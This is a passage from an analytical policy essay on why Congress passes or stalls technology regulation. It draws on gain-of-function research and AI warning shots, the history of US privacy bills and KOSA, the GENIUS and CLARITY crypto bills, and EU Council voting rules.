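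The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* concludes optimistically that Trump, having stepped in on pathogens, might do the same on AI. Washington could stop most American gain-of-function work by refusing to fund it, because public money pays for most of it. But private companies pay for the largest AI systems, so cutting off grants would not slow them. The closest equivalent in biology is privately funded pathogen research, which still has no federal ban.

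Another objection is that a disaster is more likely to bring regulation when the public can blame an industry for it. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum essay, makes this argument by comparing Covid, which looked like a natural event, with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, but it brought regulation so heavy that new plants became uneconomic. The pathogen case partly supports this argument, since the restrictions came after many Republicans had concluded that a laboratory was at fault. But it also shows that blame can take a long time to settle. As one reply to the essay points out, experts might argue for a year over whether an AI system had caused a disaster, and by then the disaster would no longer be news.

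Other critics say that Soares generalized from one case. They cite Y2K computer repairs, American help in securing Soviet nuclear weapons, and asteroid tracking as examples of governments acting sensibly. One defender answered that AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. The select-agent law is a closer comparison than the critics' examples because it concerns the same field and the same legislature. Congress passed that binding law within nine months of five anthrax deaths, but has passed no comparable statute after millions of deaths from Covid. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor predictor of the response. In the anthrax case, one of the letters had reached Daschle's office, everyone agreed that the attack was deliberate, and neither party gained by disputing the cause.

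LawrenceC, a commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, gave a different reason for hope. Governments find it easiest to do what they already know how to do, such as impose sanctions on China, and they treat AI as a national security matter. The day after Soares posted the essay, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The record on biotechnology supports LawrenceC's point, although another commenter doubted that racing China would make AI safer. Two AI researchers in the thread, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had never based their hopes on governments. They expected a serious accident to change what AI companies do, much as DNA suppliers began screening orders without a law requiring it.

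The pathogen case is still evidence that Congress itself is unable to regulate technology, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the earlier example, an able Congress would not pass a measure with weak opponents 40% of the time, so the failure raised the chance that Congress was unable from 50% to 71%. But even an able Congress has less reason to act when the president can cut off the money. If it would therefore not pass the measure 70% of the time, the chance rises only to about 59%. DNA screening is in some ways a better test, because no president can impose it on private buyers simply by attaching conditions to grants.

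## Online privacy

The United States has no general privacy law, a single statute that limits what any company may do with personal data. The issue has had low partisan salience for most of the last 26 years. Leaders of both parties say they want such a law, and voters agree. In one survey from around 2000, 82% of people in online households wanted the government to regulate how online companies use personal information. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, including 78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. The lack of a law suggests that low partisan salience is not enough to get a technical bill through Congress.

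### The attempts since 2000

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, at first left online privacy to the companies. In 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 websites. That June it reported that only 14% of its sample of American commercial sites gave any notice of how they collected information. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, which passed within months, and gave companies more time to address other privacy issues themselves.

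Two years later the FTC gave up on self-regulation. *Privacy Online* (2000) found that 88% of a random sample of sites now posted at least one statement about privacy. But only 20% of the sites that collected personal data even partly met four basic principles: telling people what the site collects, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their records, and keeping the data secure. The commission voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress to write those principles into law in general terms and let an agency settle the details, so members of Congress would not have needed to master the technology.

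Orson Swindle, who dissented from the report, told senators it was "embarrassingly flawed" (Swindle (2000), in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*). Most senators at the hearing still seemed interested in legislating, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*. But in 2001 a new FTC chair announced that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law, and after September 11 Congress turned to security. A Senate committee approved a privacy bill by Ernest Hollings in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

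In March 2018 news organizations reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. A bipartisan group of senators tried to write a bill. By late 2019 the effort had broken down, and the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee produced separate proposals. The Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wanted to keep stronger state laws and let individuals sue. The Republican, Roger Wicker, wanted to override state laws and leave enforcement to the government.

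The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 was a compromise between those positions, and a House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) notes that commentators saw novel compromises on both issues that had stopped earlier bills. The House never voted on it. In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, released the American Privacy Rights Act, which borrowed from the ADPPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). A later draft lost support among Democrats because it dropped the civil rights provisions, and House Republican leaders also opposed the bill. The committee cancelled its vote that June, shortly before the meeting was due to start.

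House Republicans wrote the next bill by themselves. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026, after more than a year of work by a group that committee chair Brett Guthrie had set up (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*). By July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable, and neither party in the Senate had made a general privacy law an immediate priority (Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

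| Year | Proposal | State laws | Individuals could sue | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Online Personal Privacy Act | Overridden | Yes, over sensitive data | Before a Senate vote |
| 2019 | Cantwell's bill | Stronger ones kept | Yes | In committee |
| 2019 | Wicker's draft | Overridden | No | In committee |
| 2022 | ADPPA | Mostly overridden | Yes, with limits | Before a House vote |
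| 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act | Mostly overridden | Yes, with limits | Committee cancelled its vote |
| 2026 | SECURE Data Act | Overridden | No | In committee |

### Preemption

California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy real estate developer, had paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the ballot, and legislators rushed a bill through within a week so that he would withdraw the measure. Voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created a state agency to enforce it.

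A company that operates nationwide wants one set of rules. A federal law provides that only if it preempts state laws, meaning that states cannot add stricter rules of their own. Preemption is therefore the main thing that businesses gain from a federal privacy law, and most Republicans will not vote for a bill without it. Members of Congress from California, however, judge a federal bill by what it would take away from their state's existing law, while members from states with no privacy law compare it with having no law.

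This difference stopped the ADPPA. The California Privacy Protection Agency told House leaders that the bill would significantly weaken the privacy Californians already had (*H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act — Oppose* (2022)). The speaker of the state Assembly accused Congress of "undermining the will of California voters" (California State Assembly's *Federal Preemption of California’s Landmark Privacy Law* (2022)). In committee, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to keep any state law that protected consumers better than the bill did, and only Californians voted for it. Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic cosponsor from Illinois, called the idea "a poison pill" because it would drive away Republicans.

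The Californians lost in committee, but House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, of San Francisco, said in early September that the bill should not override her state's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a potential death knell for the bill, and she never scheduled a vote on it.

The ADPPA may have been stronger than California's law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites three advocacy groups that compared the two on 25 features. They judged the ADPPA stronger on 14, the two roughly equal on nine, and California's law stronger on two. Under California's law, a company largely chose its own purposes for collecting data, and consumers could opt out of some uses. The ADPPA would have limited collection to what a company needed to provide a product someone had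 asked for or to serve other purposes listed in the bill.

The better argument for Pelosi's position was that Congress rarely updates its statutes, and a preemptive law stops the states from updating theirs. This resembles the fear of lock-in that can make legislators vote against a rule they currently like. *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*, an essay co-written by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, praises the ADPPA but defends California's ability to keep writing stronger laws. A federal floor would let states exceed it, but someone would have to decide which of two long and different laws is stronger overall. Brookings quotes a former FTC official who found a similar test for financial privacy hard to apply.

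### The right to sue

A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks a law, instead of waiting for a government agency to act. Supporters argue that the FTC and state attorneys general can pursue only a small share of violations, so companies could safely ignore a law that individuals cannot enforce.

Businesses object mainly to the cost of class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected. Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans entitles people to at least $1,000 for each negligent violation, without having to prove they lost money. At that rate, a company that broke the rules once for each of two million customers would owe $2 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law.

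Negotiators have to agree on who may sue, for how much, and whether the case can stay in court. The ADPPA allowed suits only for actual damages, meaning compensation for a proven loss, and exempted small businesses from some suits. These limits won Republican support, but Cantwell thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. Companies can also write contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. The law professor Myriam Gilles told a Senate panel in November 2026 that people whose lawsuits end up in secret arbitration have a right "in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

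### How a bill can fail without a party fight

Suppose 100 legislators all want a privacy law, and a bill needs 60 votes. Fifty of them want one national rule that overrides state laws and dislike lawsuits, though 40 of those would accept limited suits to get it. Another 35 insist on a right to sue and don't mind overriding state laws. The last 15 come from states with strong privacy laws and refuse any bill that overrides them.

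| Bill | Votes from the 50 | Votes from the 35 | Votes from the 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides state laws, no suits | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides state laws, limited suits | 40 | 35 | 0 | 75 |
| Keeps state laws, allows suits | 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Keeps state laws, no suits | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Only the bill that overrides state laws and allows limited suits can pass, and it would pass easily. But if one of the 15, or one of the ten who reject all lawsuits, decides what the chamber votes on, the bill never gets a vote. This can happen even when nobody cares which party gets the credit and no voter has heard of the bill.

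The ADPPA fits this description closely. Democrats controlled both chambers, and the bill's lead sponsor was a Democrat, Frank Pallone. The two people who could stop it were also Democrats, but their reasons differed, so satisfying one would not have satisfied the other. Pelosi objected to preemption, though she praised the new right to seek damages, according to ACA International (2022), a trade group for debt collectors. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held out over enforcement and other provisions.

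The ADPPA is also evidence against inferring from gridlock on guns that Congress will fail to regulate new technology. Congress passed the 2022 gun law less than a month before the committee approved the ADPPA, even though guns are a familiar and bitterly partisan issue. The same Congress did not pass the ADPPA, which dealt with a more obscure issue and had support from both parties.

### State laws and what the industry wants

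Five states had general privacy laws in late 2022, and 22 had them by June 2026. Many of the newer laws follow one that Virginia passed in 2021. They let people see and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, but they leave enforcement to the state attorney general. These laws substitute for a federal statute, but people in the other 28 states have no comparable protection.

State privacy laws also changed what companies asked Congress for. In 2000 the industry's answer to the FTC was self-regulation. After California acted, the industry wanted a federal law, and in September 2019 the heads of 51 large companies asked Congress for one that would override state laws. Chemical producers and food companies had made the same shift when states began regulating HFCs and labels on genetically engineered food, and Congress passed a law in both cases.

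Privacy differs from those cases in two ways. First, Vermont, whose labeling law alarmed the food companies, has one seat in the House, while California has 52 and in 2022 also had the Speaker. Second, a state law creates demand for a federal rule, but it also gives some people, including the agency that enforces it, something to lose if a federal rule replaces it. California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency renewed their objections in February 2023, before the new Congress had taken up a bill (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter* (2023)).

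The newer state laws also gave companies a model they liked better than the ADPPA. At a House hearing on June 3, 2026, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce praised the SECURE Data Act because "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The bill would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. It would override related state laws, and individuals could not sue. A company could collect whatever data was reasonably necessary for the purposes it disclosed. In 2022, Brookings predicted that a Republican House would write a bill that did less to protect privacy and more to preempt state laws.

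Committee members split by party over the bill, StateScoop (2026) reported. Pallone said it would stop Maryland from protecting sensitive information and take away Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Guthrie presented it as an alternative to Europe's data protection regulation. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack thought companies should have to ask before sharing anyone's data, and Cliff Bentz wondered what consent means when people, himself included, click "yes" without reading.

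Privacy law became more partisan only after the bipartisan attempts had failed, so partisanship cannot explain why Congress passed nothing between 2000 and 2022. Partisanship does make a law less likely now, because a bill without a right to sue would need Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

### Narrower laws that passed

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act became law in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill, four months after the FTC asked for it. Websites must get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC writes the rules and enforces them alongside state attorneys general. The law overrides inconsistent state rules and gives parents no right to sue, the same terms that Democrats reject in the SECURE Data Act. In 1998, however, no state had a major children's privacy law to defend, and few companies earned much from children's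 data. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, websites that collected children's data were still the only ones under mandatory federal privacy rules in 2000.

Congress also passed privacy rules for medical records and banks in the 1990s, and both let stronger state laws stand. Companies can more easily accept a federal minimum when it covers a single industry, because they have fewer state rules to compare.

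The best-known recent law concerns TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to bar the app from American app stores unless ByteDance sold it. House leaders then put the measure into a package with aid to Ukraine and Israel, and President Biden signed the package on April 24, seven weeks after the bill's introduction. About 170 million Americans used the app, so the public knew the subject well, but the parties had not taken opposite sides. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok as president, opposed the 2024 bill, but most House Republicans voted for it.

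The TikTok law avoided the usual privacy disputes over state preemption and private lawsuits, because no state law competed with it and the attorney general would enforce it. The main company that stood to lose was foreign, which made it easier to present the law as a matter of national security, as with the BIOSECURE Act. The law was only a partial regulatory success, because it restricts who may own an app but leaves other companies free to collect the same data. Enforcement was also weak. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the deadline for a sale several times. In January 2026, ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

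The same package barred data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The House had approved that rule by 414 votes to 0, but Congress remained unable to agree on what American companies may do with the data.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had even broader support than the ADPPA. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but it died in the House that winter. Free-speech groups argue that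 platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability, and House Republican leaders shared some of that concern.

In June 2026 the House passed its own version, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds required by the fast procedure that leaders used. The bill had left committee on a party-line vote in March, and Guthrie and Pallone then rewrote it together. Their deal lets states keep or pass stricter laws, an arrangement that Schakowsky had called a poison pill in 2022 (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026)). Evidently the parties can compromise on preemption when a bill covers only children.

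The chambers still disagree about the duty of care. The House's KIDS Act requires platforms only to have "reasonable policies" on a list of harms. Critics say companies could use this weaker standard to defend themselves against families who are suing them, which revives the old question of when people can sue a company in another form. Blumenthal called the House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

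Blumenthal then asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, and members in each chamber treat the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Senate leaders could overcome his objection by giving the bill several days of floor time. Evidence from 2024 suggests it would pass, but the House would still have to accept the text. In June, the White House had offered to support KOSA in return for a block on state AI laws, which tied the bill to another dispute over preemption (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026).

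By mid-November, a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had a clearer path to passage than KOSA. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. According to Mollenkamp, it is in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. A right to sue can therefore win support from both parties when the victims are few and the wrong is extreme. KOSA has only until this Congress ends in early January to pass.

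## Crypto

Privacy bills failed in several Congresses, each with its own leaders and deals, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Cryptocurrency allows a closer comparison because the 2025–2026 Congress passed one major bill and stalled on another. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can trade without a bank because many computers record who owns them on a shared ledger. The GENIUS Act, which covers tokens meant to hold a fixed value, became law in July 2025. The CLARITY Act, which would cover most of the rest of the market, passed the House the same week but failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026.

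President Trump and the industry backed both bills, and both needed 60 votes in the Senate. The same members served under the same rules, and the parties stayed as far apart on guns as before. Gridlock on familiar issues therefore can't explain why only one of the bills became law.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

A stablecoin is a token that holders expect to exchange for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. The issuer typically takes in dollars, buys safe assets and keeps the interest. As with a bank, holders may all try to cash out at once if they doubt the assets are there. TerraUSD, which relied on trades in a sister token instead of cash reserves to hold its price, collapsed in May 2022, and the two tokens lost about $40 billion in value. In March 2023 USDC, a large stablecoin with real reserves, briefly fell below 88 cents because its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion in Silicon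 Valley Bank when it failed.

The GENIUS Act allows only licensed companies to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. For every dollar of tokens, an issuer must hold a dollar in cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities due within 93 days, or similar assets. It must publish the contents of its reserves every month, have an accounting firm examine the report, and follow anti-money-laundering rules. If it goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserves. It may not pay holders interest or suggest that the government insures the tokens. Issuers with up to $10 billion in tokens can choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones.

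Congress wrote these limits into the statute and left matters such as capital requirements to the bank regulators. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

### The votes on the two bills

The CLARITY Act is a more ambitious bill. American law treats a token as a security, like a share in a company, if buyers invest in a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires sellers of securities to disclose information to investors. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises contracts based on the prices of commodities such as wheat and oil. It can also prosecute fraud in sales of the commodities themselves, but it has no general power to license the exchanges where people buy them.

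The CLARITY Act would define which tokens each agency oversees and give most of the oversight to the CFTC, a far smaller regulator, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

| Stage | GENIUS Act | CLARITY Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking Committee | 18–6, with five Democrats in favor (March 2025) | 15–9, with two Democrats in favor (May 2026) |
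| Senate Agriculture Committee | Not involved | Approved with Republican votes alone (January 2026) |
| House, July 17, 2025 | 308–122, with 102 Democrats in favor | 294–134, with 78 Democrats in favor |
| First Senate vote to end debate | 48–49, with no Democrats in favor (May 8, 2025) | 49–50, with no Democrats in favor (September 15, 2026) |
| What followed in the Senate | 66–32 to end debate 11 days later, then 68–30 to pass the bill | No second vote by late October 2026 |

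The first Senate votes on the two bills look almost the same. The Congressional Record for May 2025 shows that the GENIUS Act failed its first cloture vote, 48 to 49. Spiegelstuff (2025), a newsletter, reported that Democrats friendly to crypto had withdrawn their support because Republican leaders called the vote before the two sides had finished negotiating. According to Chaitin's *Crypto Bill Falters In Senate*, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, switched his vote to no because Senate rules let only a member of the winning side ask for another vote. Anyone who scored the bill in mid-May would have recorded gridlock, but the negotiators finished the deal, and the bill passed the Senate on June 17 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery).

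The bill ran into trouble again in the House, this time from the right. PYMNTS reported that 13 Republican hardliners joined the Democrats to block a procedural motion that both crypto bills needed. The hardliners wanted a ban on a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve, and party leaders won them over within two days. The House then voted on the CLARITY Act, and the Congressional Record's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025) gives the result.

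The Senate vote in September 2026 was roll call vote 234, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against advancing the bill, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted no for the same tactical reason as Thune had in 2025, so the bill actually had 50 supporters and needed ten Democrats.

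### Breadth

A broad bill gives more groups something to oppose. The Senate's CLARITY text grew from 278 pages in January 2026 to more than 600 in July, and two committees had to work on it. The GENIUS Act was much shorter and needed only one committee.

The House votes show roughly how much Democratic support the CLARITY Act lost by covering a broader subject. On the same day, under the same president, 102 House Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act and 78 for the CLARITY Act, about three-quarters as many. Eighteen Senate Democrats had voted to pass the GENIUS Act. If their support had fallen by the same proportion, about 14 would have backed the CLARITY Act, giving it 64 votes with the 50 Republicans. This estimate is probably too high, since House members could vote yes knowing that the Senate would rewrite the bill. But the broader subject alone doesn't explain the drop from 18 Democratic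 votes to none. Most of the change came from the text the Senate wrote or from events in the 14 months between the votes.

### The banks and interest on stablecoins

The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest, but it doesn't clearly bar exchanges from rewarding customers for holding stablecoins. An issuer with $50 billion in tokens outstanding that earned 4% on its reserves would receive $2 billion a year, and it could pass part of that to an exchange to pay customers. Banks regard these rewards as interest under another name. If people moved their savings into stablecoins, the money would go into Treasury securities and banks would have less to lend. According to Webull, crypto companies reply that the banks want to ban competition.

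James Q. Wilson called this kind of contest, in which one organized group gains at another's expense, interest-group politics. The fight delayed the CLARITY Act at least twice. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote after Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, withdrew its support, partly over limits on rewards. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) found the delay paradoxical because there was broad agreement that the market needed clearer rules. In July, Ron Hammond, head of policy at the crypto firm Wintermute, attributed another delay partly to the banks' successful strategy of dragging out the debate (Fortune, 2026).

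The banks' opposition did not decide the vote, however, because the bill would have been seven votes short even with all 53 Republicans in favor. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that three Republicans other than Tillis voted no and cited possible harm to community bank lending. One was Susan Collins of Maine. Josh Hawley had already come out against the bill, and its supporters expected Rand Paul to oppose it too. If those two were the others, the bill got only one fewer Republican vote than the GENIUS Act, which both men had voted against.

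According to NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company, the dispute over interest was largely resolved by July, though Stablecoin Insider still listed it as open in August. The dispute was between two industries with allies in both parties, so it was not a salient partisan issue. Its main effect was probably to push the vote into the election season.

### The president's crypto income

Trump and his family own stakes in crypto businesses, including one that launched a stablecoin in March 2025. In *On Crypto, Congress Has a Moment of Clarity*, ethics advocates Canter and Swartz (2026) put his 2025 crypto income at more than $1.4 billion, based on his financial disclosure. They argue that no one can trust a crypto bill backed by the White House while the president keeps those holdings.

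Twelve Senate Democrats included ethics rules in the framework they published in September 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act momentum slows to a crawl as lawmakers clash*, the January draft weakened these rules and the May draft left them out. Republicans put ethics provisions back in July, but seven Democratic negotiators found them inadequate. Days before the vote, The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reported no significant changes to the ethics provisions. The White House then offered new language, according to The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026). Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* reported that Democrats still said the limits were too weak.

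The conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation, because it already existed when Congress passed the GENIUS Act. That law does not stop a president from profiting from a stablecoin, and 18 Senate Democrats voted for it anyway. The House version of the CLARITY Act had no ethics safeguards, and 78 House Democrats voted for it. By September 2026 the sums were larger and public, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

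Fortune reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had directed his party in July to focus its campaign on Trump and alleged corruption. A Democrat who then voted for Trump's crypto bill would have undercut that message. "The votes are there, but the election politics are louder," Hammond said.

Whether a president should profit from an industry his appointees regulate made crypto a partisan issue. Voters could have a view on that question without knowing what a blockchain is, and they were not divided over custody rules or the powers of the CFTC. Abortion had a similar effect on the cloning bills. The timing of the dispute also fits Frances Lee's account of party competition, in which conflict grows when control of Congress is at stake.

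The objection may still have been sincere, and it was not limited to Democrats. In its July vote count, NYDIG assumed that Tillis, a Republican, would withhold his support unless the ethics language became stronger. A different president, or the same one without crypto holdings, might have signed a version of this bill in 2026.

### The calendar

The GENIUS Act passed the Senate 17 months before the midterm elections, when little else was competing for floor time. The CLARITY Act cleared the Banking Committee in mid-May 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, disputes over rewards, ethics and the Agriculture Committee's provisions then held it up for months. In late July Thune moved a college sports bill ahead of it. He filed for cloture early on August 8, at the end of an overnight session, which set the vote for the day after the Senate returned from recess.

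Scarce floor time explains part of this, but an election also makes it politically riskier to help the other side. Hammond expected that risk to fade after the election. A vote after November 3 would test this, since the text could stay the same without the pressure of the campaign.

### Campaign money

The crypto industry spends more on elections than its size would suggest. Long (2026) reports that it spent more than $119 million supporting friendly candidates in 2024, and Davis-Diver gives $133 million for congressional races in that cycle. The industry spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of the industry. Davis-Diver reports that by September 2026 it had spent another $206 million on the midterms, more than any other corporate interest.

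The crypto industry's political spending could help explain why two crypto bills reached the Senate floor when a privacy bill never has. It can't explain why the GENIUS Act passed and the CLARITY Act did not, because spending rose while Democratic support fell from 18 votes to none. The industry's main political fund spent about $10 million to help elect Ruben Gallego of Arizona in 2024. He voted for the GENIUS Act, and he and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland were the only Democrats to support the CLARITY Act in committee, according to Schoeff's *Senate Banking approves crypto market structure bill*. Neither voted to advance it on the floor. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election in a closely divided state, voted for the GENIUS Act, according to a vote list published by White, a critic of the industry, but he did not vote to advance the CLARITY Act either.

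Davis-Diver, writing in a left-wing magazine, concludes that public anger at Trump's crypto business had more influence than the industry's money. A more cautious reading is that the money influences members of Congress while an issue is obscure, because accepting it then does them little harm with voters. Once a bill becomes a symbol of Trump, a Democrat who fears the industry will spend money to defeat them must also consider the risk of angering their own supporters.

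### Whether a law the industry wanted is regulation

The GENIUS Act counts as a regulatory success, regardless of who asked for it, because it will make issuing payment stablecoins without a license illegal and restrict the assets that can back them. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin and holds some of its reserves in bitcoin, gold and loans, announced a separate token for the American market in September 2025. The act changed much less for Circle, which already held mostly short-term Treasury securities and published monthly reports.

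The act also removes constraints by providing that a licensed stablecoin is neither a security nor a commodity, which takes the SEC out of most disputes about it. Supporters such as Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, accepted the bill as imperfect but better than the existing patchwork of state licenses for stablecoin issuers. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it as too weak on consumer protection and financial stability, and as a gift to the president's business. Thune, who supported it, called it a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News, so the two sides partly agree about what the law does but disagree about whether that is enough.

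USDC's fall in 2023 is a useful test of the critics' point. The act still lets issuers keep reserves in bank deposits, so a bank failure could cause a similar fall unless regulators limit how much an issuer may hold at one bank. But an issuer that follows the law cannot run a scheme like TerraUSD's. This constraint is real but modest, which is about what the theory of quiet politics would predict for a law whose details few voters followed.

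The CLARITY Act would be harder to score. Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, argued before the vote that "whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated". *The Facts* (2026), from the Senate Banking Committee's Republican majority, presents the bill as a set of enforceable protections against fraud and money laundering. The September text would also have required some trading services that only appear to be decentralized (run by software with no company in charge) to register with the CFTC. Critics said that moving most tokens from the SEC to the much smaller CFTC was a way to escape scrutiny, which the industry denied.

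If the critics are right, the bill that failed in September was partly deregulatory. Many of the senators who stopped it wanted stricter rules, so treating the vote as evidence that Congress cannot regulate crypto would misread their motives. The vote shows that Congress could not agree on a general law, even though nearly everyone involved said the market needed one.

### Regulators and the bill after the defeat

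Without a statute, crypto policy depends on who runs the agencies. The SEC took crypto companies to court under President Biden, and its chair under Trump, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry. A later president could tighten the current loose policy, but the CLARITY Act would make much of it permanent. Senators who want strict rules therefore have a reason to wait, because they again fear lock-in. The industry wants a law because it likes the current policy and expects to lose it eventually.

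Before the vote, the CFTC had said it would go ahead with crypto rules whether or not the CLARITY Act passed (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*). The SEC can already exempt companies from its requirements, so it can loosen its rules without Congress. But the CFTC cannot give itself the general authority over token exchanges that the bill would have granted. Agencies can therefore deliver much of what the industry wanted from the CLARITY Act, but less of the supervision that the bill would have added. And after *Loper Bright*, courts need not accept the CFTC's interpretation of how much authority its existing statute gives it.

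The bill was still pending on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The day before, Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who leads the Senate's work on digital assets, had blamed Democrats for rejecting the bill's rules on how exchanges must hold customers' money. Tillis's tactical vote allows Republican leaders to call another vote before this Congress ends in early January. The European Union adopted a general crypto law in 2023. Lummis has warned that if the bill fails this year, the United States could go without one until 2030, Coin360 reported.

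## The same technologies in other legislatures

The European Union's 2023 crypto law covers most of what the CLARITY Act would cover in the United States. The EU also has a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, and a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. It passed these laws during years when its member governments were deadlocked over asylum and tax. Comparing the EU with the United States helps separate the effect of the subject being regulated from the effect of American rules and parties. An older case is the law on human embryos that the British Parliament passed in 1990.

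### Qualified majority and unanimity

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where one minister votes for each of the 27 governments, must then agree on the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On some subjects, including tax, the Council must be unanimous, so a single government can veto a proposal.

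Suppose each of the 27 governments independently had a 95% chance of accepting a bill. All 27 would accept it only about one time in four, but a qualified majority would almost certainly do so.

| Proposal | Rule in the Council | Proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common base for corporate tax | Unanimity | 2011 | Never adopted |
| GDPR | Qualified majority | January 2012 | Adopted April 2016 |
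| Asylum reform | Qualified majority | 2016 | Abandoned, then replaced by a package adopted in May 2024 |
| Tax on large internet companies | Unanimity | March 2018 | Abandoned in 2019 |
| Crypto-assets regulation | Qualified majority | September 2020 | Adopted May 2023 |
| AI Act | Qualified majority | April 2021 | Adopted May 2024 |

The internet tax is the best evidence that the voting rule matters, because it was aimed at some of the same companies as the GDPR. Its main opponents, Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, had about 4% of the EU's population and could not have stopped it under qualified majority voting. Proposals that need unanimity can still pass, though. The EU adopted a minimum corporate tax in December 2022, after Hungary dropped its veto as part of a wider deal over EU funds.

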